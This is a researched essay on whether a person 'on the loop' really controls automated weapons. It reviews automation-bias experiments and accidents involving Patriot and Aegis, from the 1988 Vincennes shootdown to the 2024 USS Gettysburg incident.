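# Human supervision of automated weapons: is being "on the loop" real control?

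## What supervision "on the loop" requires, and how people perform at it in experiments

Some weapons, including ship-defence guns, anti-missile batteries and certain drones, can pick out a target and fire at it without waiting for an order. Armed forces often post someone at a screen who can call off the attack, and military writers describe that person as "on the loop". Supporters argue that this arrangement keeps people in charge of the decisions that matter while the machine works at its own pace. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee in 2020 that it would let the United States make decisions "at the speed of relevance". Critics answer that the person at the screen often controls very little. *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (Leins and Kaspersen, 2021) argues that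 people get bored watching machines, that the machines act too fast for anyone to object, and that no single person understands all the parts. Some of this dispute is about words, but much of it is about how people behave when they supervise machines, which psychologists can test.

### The three categories, and what silence means in each

The concept of a human "in the loop" is older than the debate on autonomous weapons. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The middle position, "on the loop", grew out of engineering research on supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals and watches while a computer runs the system from moment to moment. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how the engineer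 Thomas Sheridan came to the idea through space flight. On a long mission, a signal takes minutes or hours to arrive, so a controller on Earth cannot steer the craft in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the ground and the computers on board. Real-time human control is also difficult in air defence, where signals arrive at once but an incoming missile leaves very little time to respond.

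Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories. In plain terms:

- In the loop: the weapon does not fire unless a person authorises the engagement, meaning the firing at a particular target.
- On the loop: the weapon fires unless a person stops it.
- Out of the loop: once someone has activated or launched the weapon, it selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene.

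The Pentagon's term for the middle category is "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The 2012 report counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was formally on the loop but the supervision was very limited, though it gave no measure of how limited it had to be.

Sheridan ranked automation on a ten-level scale, and the border between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between levels five and six. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The equipment and the operator may be the same at both levels, but if the operator doesn't respond, the weapon fires only at level six.

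Suppose the system has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile and proposes to fire. The operator may approve, with probability *a*, object, with probability *o*, or fail to answer in time, with probability *n*, and the three add up to 1. A weapon that needs approval shoots the aircraft down with probability *a*, while one that fires unless vetoed does so with probability *a* + *n*. If operators approved 5 times in 100, objected 75 times and stayed silent 20 times (invented figures), the first weapon would make the mistake 5 times and the second 25 times. Boredom, doubt, a second task or a dead radio link can each keep an operator from answering in time, which raises *n*.

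Armed forces have a good reason to accept this, because a weapon that fires only with approval won't stop a real missile if the operator doesn't respond. The calculation also ignores the possibility that operators who know nothing will fire without them may pay closer attention, which would make *n* smaller for them.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) also count some weapons that need human approval as "on the loop", namely those where a program picks the target and the person only reacts to its choice. They add that at machine speed, a required approval can become just a chance to veto the program's choice before time runs out. This seems right about the pressure on the operator, but it is less convincing as a description of the weapon, which still doesn't fire without approval. The distinction in *Losing Humanity* is therefore more useful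 for judging control.

The categories describe only a person's position relative to the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the loop concept altogether, objects that they set no threshold for the quality of the involvement, so a person who is asleep counts as much as one who is awake. Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on which task the loop is taken to cover. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car and on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead.

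### What a supervisor needs

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures in which such systems shot down airliners and friendly military aircraft. From this work they drew three conditions for what diplomats and campaigners call meaningful human control, the standard that human control over force must be real and not just formal. The list below starts with these three conditions and adds two more to make a test for any weapon with a human supervisor.

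- The supervisor understands how the system decides, including its known weaknesses. An operator who does not know which objects the system tends to misidentify has no reason to be suspicious at the right moment.
- The supervisor knows the situation. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness: knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next.
- The supervisor has the capacity to question the machine's judgement, which takes both some independent information and a willingness to use it.
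- The supervisor has time to do so.
- The supervisor has a working means to stop the attack.

Bode and Watts mention the power to abort almost in passing, as if it were obvious. They treat speed as one cause of lost control, but time should be a separate condition, because a crew can meet all the others and still have too little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer as saying that the operator of an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds has half a second to overrule it. Engineers can check these last two conditions by inspecting the system's wiring and measuring the time available. The capacity to question is harder to check, and most of the experiments concern it.

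The title *Meaning-less Human Control* is a pun on two senses of "meaning less". In the first, control lacks significance because the systems work so fast, on such complex tasks and with such demands on their operators, that nobody can deliberate about a particular engagement. In the second, control has come to mean less over time. Each upgrade automates a few more tasks, and the human role considered acceptable shrinks a little, although no one decided that it should. Checking a weapon against the five conditions would reveal the first problem but could miss the second, because a weapon could meet all five today even if its crew did much more twenty years ago.

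### Automation bias

The usual psychological reason for doubting the supervisor is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error by acting wrongly because the machine advised it.

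In the arithmetic above, commission errors contribute to *a* and omission errors to *n*. A system that has misidentified an airliner usually shows it as a hostile target like any other, so the supervisor has to notice without prompting that something is wrong. Omission errors therefore matter at least as much as commission errors when the supervisor is on the loop, though experimenters have recently focused more on commission errors.

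Two background findings suggest that the supervisor's job is hard to do well. Hawley and colleagues cite research on vigilance in which even highly motivated operators struggled to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Supervisors also get little practice at spotting failures in a reliable system, and Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that the more reliable the automation, the more harm it does when it fails.

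### Experiments on watching a machine

An early test, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, half of them with the aid. The group that relied on instruments alone did better. According to the magazine, the group with the aid did not come close to its response rate.

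*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how people handled exactly the same events on the same tasks with and without an automated aid. It traces the omission errors, in which people missed events, to the presence of the aid and not to general complacency. On events where the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than those who did not. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does, and the harm is very great when a failure could lead to an airliner being shot down.

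In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied the instructions. The crews were as likely as solo performers to miss events that the automation failed to indicate, and as likely to follow a wrong directive that other information contradicted. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong directives) but not omission errors (missing events). This is discouraging for on-the-loop supervision of weapons, because people who have learned to distrust bad advice may still overlook what the machine fails to flag.

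Experienced professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of modern "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials, on flights designed to give them chances to make both kinds of error. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Because this comparison relied on what pilots said after the flights, it may show only that careful pilots feel responsible. When pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there, which should worry accident investigators.

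### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

More recent experiments use a different design, in which a person makes a judgement, a machine offers advice, and the experimenter records whether the person changes their answer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest of these studies in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it with soldiers in training. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the wing's taper, the shape of the wingtip and the tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. Once they had answered, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, recommended an answer, and they could keep or change their own. The experimenters described the teammate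 as thoroughly tested or as still in training, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

Among the 9,000 participants, automation bias followed a curve resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate what they know. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that people with no knowledge of a technology tend to fear and reject it, while slight familiarity can make them overconfident. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

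The repeat took place in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In just the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told the teammate was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not, whereas this information made little difference to the civilians.

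Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap but admit they cannot prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They were also much worse at the task in the practice rounds, getting 52% correct against 77% for the military group.

The same study is less persuasive on the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45.1% of the civilians' trials and 44.4% of the cadets' (229 of 516), and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, make about 519 trials, so the 516 must be nearly all the rounds in which an AI gave advice. About half of that advice was correct, or some 258 trials. To reject correct advice 229 times, cadets would have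 had to start from the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those trials, on a task where they scored 77% in practice. The coding counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, and most of these people were probably right already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the non-switching, but it probably explains most of it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides better evidence for distrust. It reports two experiments using a close replica the team built of an AI system that recommends targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially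 where many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result deserves weight because the participants were the right people and the system resembled a real one. It counts against the common assumption that soldiers simply defer to a machine. The participants preferred human sources to a machine, but people can trust a machine less than an officer and still trust it more than it deserves. The effect of the added detail can also be read in two ways. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but Kahn and colleagues point to research in which simplistic or mentally taxing explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

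In a simulation study from the Australian Army Research Centre on decisions to use lethal force, researchers watched what people did instead of asking them, and concluded that some may give a machine's advice no consideration at all. So over-reliance on machines varies with how much people know, what the machine shows them, and what is at stake.

### From volunteers to crews

These results don't apply directly to a weapon crew in combat, which might do better or worse. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. A trained crew knows its equipment far better and has far more reason to care. But it may have watched an empty screen for hours before it has to act, and it may believe that the object on the radar is about to kill it.

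The machine's error rate in the aircraft task was also unrealistic, since half its advice was wrong and no army would field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets may therefore do worse with a fielded system than their 8.3% suggests.

The outcome also depends on more than individual psychology. If procedures instruct a crew to trust the system more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who follows them can allow a wrong shot without showing any bias. Kahn and colleagues make this point and apply it to Lavender, the system Israel used in Gaza to list suspected combatants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds for each decision were probably incorrect, and that the outcomes reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen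 to accept.

A more basic gap for weapons on the loop is that none of these experiments gave a person a few seconds to stop a weapon that would otherwise fire, so none of them measures *n* directly. The aircraft-identification and targeting studies test advice to someone who then decides, as a person in the loop does, so they bear on *a*, the chance of approving a mistake. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure omission errors. The flight simulators come closer, because the participants had to watch a system and catch what it missed. The closest thing to data on *n* is the record of crews who have held the job. John Hawley, who co-wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, formed his view that people do it poorly from the Army's Patriot missile batteries.

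## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and John Hawley's analysis

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A small crew in each battery's control van watches the radar's tracks, which are the system's records of detected objects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, then led the Army Research Laboratory's study of what had gone wrong.

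### Patriot's two modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew is in the loop and must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop and can only halt an engagement. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. In early studies, Hawley found its algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

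The Gulf War of 1991 changed this practice. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army still came home overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF inquiry. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's computer matched the descent to the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery.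 The system sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have matched those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF, though these would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both types. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013),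 in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judges this relay too slow to check a target in time. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British summary describes a decision to fire, saying that the crew "launched the missile" and could have "delayed firing", but it does not name the battery's mode. Hawley blames automatic mode for both shootdowns and writes that the system could "remain" in it after the Tornado was shot down. The summary does list "autonomous" operation among the causes, but McCarthy explains that this meant the battery had no data link to its headquarters. The British account deserves more weight because the board examined the Tornado shot itself and had witness statements from both countries. A person most likely authorised the engagement, which would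 make the case formally in the loop.

The sources also disagree about the time available. Hawley put it at less than ten seconds in a 2007 report, while the inquiry put it at a minute. The inquiry's figure is more credible, because Hawley gave his in passing, as an example of how little time ballistic missiles allow, and the system had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

### The F/A-18

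After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the predicted target. With no missile to find, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

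The standby order was meant to put a human decision back into an automatic process, but the same action both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, and the system fired without anyone deciding to shoot or stopping the shot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, because it judged that the evidence for doing so was available. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Even if the board was right about the evidence, it doesn't follow that anyone could have been expected to piece it together while the missile was in the air.

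### Why one error in 20,000 was too many

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days of war. Over the same period, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. The two mistaken shootdowns look rare when measured against sorties, at about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units that Hawley (2007) counts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

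Both figures are correct, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose the system fires on a fraction *f* of *N* friendly sorties and on all *M* enemy missiles. The share of its shots fired at friendly aircraft is then *fN* / (*fN* + *M*). The first row below gives the record of 2003, and the others change one number at a time.

| Wrong shots per friendly sortie | Enemy missiles | Expected wrong shots in 41,000 sorties | Wrong share of all shots |
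|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 9 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

A system that is right about friendly aircraft 99.9% of the time would have shot down 41 of them. To keep wrong shots to 1% of the total, the Patriot would have had to be more than twenty times as reliable as it was. If there had been a thousand missiles to shoot at, its actual error rate would have mattered much less. A crew told only that the system is very reliable can't tell which of these situations it is in. The label "anti-radiation missile" was especially misleading in 2003, because the only American shot at a target with that label hit the Tornado.

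These rates are rough. With so few events, the same underlying risk could easily have produced no wrong shots or four. Sorties are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because some aircraft never came near a battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. The F/A-18 case also began with a false track, which is a different fault from misidentifying an aircraft.

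Sources also count the incidents differently. The Board lists three cases of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own side) because it includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery the pilot took for an enemy one. Ding also includes this case, which gives three of 12 engagements, or 25%. Two of 11 is the better figure for how often Patriot fired wrongly, since Patriot didn't fire in the F-16 incident.

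### Hawley's explanation

Hawley had expected something like this. In 1992, he wrote a paper on how people supervise automated systems and urged caution about using Patriot in automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

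A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the old paper had "predicted everything". This is hard to check because the laboratory did not publish the paper until 2005, in a version by Hawley and colleagues that cites research from as late as 2004. Hawley himself claims only that his field can predict what kinds of error automation will cause, not when or how often they will happen.

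In his 2007 report, Hawley traces the shootdowns to what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would catch these errors, but it never tested that assumption or warned trainees about the problem. Crews learned to fight air battles much as they learned to set up the equipment, through what the Army's own board called "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its air defence branch encouraged crews to trust the system "without question".

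In Hawley's account, the Army itself taught automation bias, and crews who fired were doing what their instructors wanted. He also criticizes his own profession. He reviewed two decades of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they dealt largely with matters such as controls, displays and symbols, and never with whether anyone could still supervise the system effectively.

By 2017, Hawley had become more pessimistic. He wrote that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials thought this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He was no longer sure what training would be adequate, and he wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

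If poor training took away the crew's control, better training should restore it, but it won't if people are simply bad at supervising machines. Patriot's history doesn't show which explanation is right, because by 2017 the Army had not adopted the new approach to training that experts had recommended.

### Rival explanations

Other accounts put less emphasis on the crews' role. The Defense Science Board blamed the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It found that a battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars or aircraft. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the routes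 planners gave returning aircraft. Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

For the Tornado, these findings fit well with Hawley's. The Patriot crew did not know how readily the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, could not see the wider situation, had no second source of identification, and were not encouraged to doubt the first. They had about a minute and a way to abort. A person can therefore have full formal authority over a shot and still lack most of what they need to use it well. IFF problems explain less about the F/A-18 shootdown, because a reply from the aircraft would not have shown that a separate missile track was false.

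Ding traces the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials set the requirements first, contractors build to them, and operators try the product near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this is why known faults stayed in Patriot. Ding also argues that even experienced crews could have done little, because the IFF failures left them so little time and information.

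The theory explains well why the faults lasted so long, but it is less convincing on what crews could have done. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and McCarthy notes that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if headquarters had supplied them. Neither remedy required new software. Ding's example of the alternative is a flight-planning program that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and relied on in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. It performed well, but it was not a weapon, so we can learn little about shootdowns from it.

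### What accident inquiries cannot show

The public record doesn't show how often operators stopped a wrong shot, because inquiries begin only when supervision has failed. If a crew recognises a friendly aircraft and holds its fire, there is no wreckage to examine and usually no report. Suppose that Patriot wrongly proposed 100 shots in 2003 and people stopped 98 of them. Supervision would have worked very well, but the accident record would look the same as if Patriot had proposed only the two shots that went ahead and supervision had achieved nothing. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. This hints at many more near misses, but a lock-on is not yet a decision to fire.

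The inquiries also did not compare the Patriot with weapons that people aim and fire themselves. The F-16 pilot who attacked the Patriot battery made the same kind of mistake without an automatic mode.

The loss of three American F-15s in Kuwait in 2026 shouldn't yet count for or against Patriot, because the cause has not been established. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced on 2 March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM did not specify what had fired and said that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) repeated the friendly-fire attribution in May. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that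 a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three, but calls it uncorroborated. If the report is true, the error was a pilot's.

### Prudent use, and what the Army changed

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew trying to approve every shot could be overwhelmed. He warns that operators can also trust a machine too little and hold it back when they need its speed. The last row of the table shows that wrong shots become a small share of the total when there are many real targets, which supports his view.

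Hawley sets three conditions for using automated weapons prudently. Users must accept that the system makes mistakes, and they must learn from experience when to trust it. Crews need real expertise, which they acquire by practising difficult cases. Developers must test designs with skilled operators early enough to change the designs.

The Army has only partly met these conditions. It accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of firing decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews in tests continued to make similar errors, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

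The strictest change came right after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing in 2017.

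A few years after the invasion, the Army tested new software and a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters because it no longer thought two people in a van could handle engagements. Hawley compares the centre to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a larger team shares the work.

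## Aegis and Phalanx: operating modes and accidents

The Aegis system on those cruisers does much the same job as Patriot. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computers guide the ship's Standard Missiles towards them, and it too can fire without an order. But the Navy has used Aegis differently, and the way it has done so is the best argument that people can really control such a weapon.

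### How an Aegis crew sets the automation

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues draw on Navy documents to describe how the Aegis crew writes rules beforehand, called doctrine statements, and switches them on as needed. This is more flexible than the four modes that popular accounts often list, with names such as "automatic special" and "casualty".

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
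|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile |
| IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Sends IFF queries within a set area, labels tracks, and clears presumed false tracks from the screen | Sets the conditions; can use any or all of the three |
| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fires |
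| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

A crew might write a rule that labels a track hostile if it is within 20 nautical miles, heading for the ship at more than 500 knots and not answering IFF queries (the figures are invented). Each condition depends on equipment that can fail. If the ship's IFF breaks down, every friendly aircraft meets the last condition.

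Under Auto SM the crew is in the loop, and under Auto-Special it is on the loop. The identification rules matter in both modes. Even a person who authorises a shot may be relying on a label that a rule assigned. If a Drop-Track rule removes a real aircraft from the screen as clutter, the crew cannot see the aircraft to question how it was classified.

Besides halting an engagement, the crew can prevent a launch. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes hardware cut-outs that disable the power, and a "FIS" key (for "fire inhibit switch") that turns between red and green. With the key on red, a crew can test its doctrine statements without any risk of a launch, and can find a badly written rule before anyone is killed.

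Scharre calls Aegis "a dangerous dog kept on a tight leash". He asked Galluch, a Navy captain with a thirty-year career, about setting a ship to Auto-Special, turning the key to green and having everyone leave. It was the only question in their four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer immediately. He eventually said that a fully autonomous weapon would need long testing, and that the Navy should expect something like the Vincennes disaster at the start.

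### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to argue that an organisation can make its own people more or less prone to automation bias. The two systems have almost the same settings, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Different sailors watch the radar, the IFF replies, the radio emissions and the data links, so one can use their own source to contradict another. Of the five conditions for real supervision, this division of work helps most with the capacity to question the machine.

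The comparison rests on manuals and staffing, and nobody has counted how many wrong shots each service's crews prevented. Navy crews are also larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of attitude and crew size.

Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned sailors their IFF equipment might be faulty, which shows a healthy distrust of the machine. But the same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice would know the equipment could fail and would still treat the lack of a correct reply as a reason to fire.

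### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and about four minutes later decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

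According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy's inquiry established that Aegis had supplied correct altitude data showing the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Some accounts blame the crew's trust in the computer, but this was not a commission error in the usual sense, because the machine's information was right.

Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian and presenting the case as one of bias against automation. Both claims seem too strong. Aegis measures altitude, but by their own description, a plane's identity comes from the crew or from a rule the crew has set. Misreading a number also doesn't show that someone distrusted it, and the sailors who called out "descending" probably thought they were reading from the system.

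Ding offers several possible reasons for the mistake. The display did not show how fast a track's altitude was changing. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with a later one. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems and argued for an indicator that would do this automatically. He recalls screaming at his boss about it. Operators may also have confused altitude with range, which was falling as the airliner approached.

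A later reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway, suggests another cause. The Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474. Aegis may have changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another ship was already using for it, and given 4474 to an American plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received data about the American plane, which was descending. Aegis gave no alert when it changed a track number.

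If Dotterway is right, the crew did rely on the machine, by assuming, as almost anyone would, that a label would stay attached to the same object. If the operators confused range with altitude, they made an ordinary reading error under stress. The Navy and Congress emphasised "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret what they see as one. Automation bias is the weakest of these explanations. The case still counts against the idea that a human decision guarantees control, because the shot required the crew's authorisation and they gave it without an accurate picture of what they were shooting at.

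The Navy's sea trials of Aegis could not show how a crew would handle an ambiguous aircraft that nobody expected. Congress's auditors found that crews in the trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threats in advance. The auditors published their review three weeks after the shootdown, but had conducted the interviews for it before the shootdown.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

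The best recent evidence is an incident in the Red Sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times gives the sequence of events in Universal Time.

At about 17:00 on 21 December, the carrier Harry S. Truman launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the jets to defend against drones and missiles. As the last jets returned, people on the cruiser Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to land its helicopter, and restored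 it only shortly before firing. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning.

Between 23:25 and 23:26 the Gettysburg fired two missiles at what its crew took to be anti-ship cruise missiles. The two men in the first jet saw one missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire. If a sailor stopped that shot, it was a successful intervention of a kind that accident records seldom include.

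A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed at 23:25 that a supposed missile now carried the symbol of a friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

That delay is damning, but there was less time to act than it suggests. Both missiles launched within about a minute of each other, so only an order in the first minute could have prevented the second launch. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second launch.

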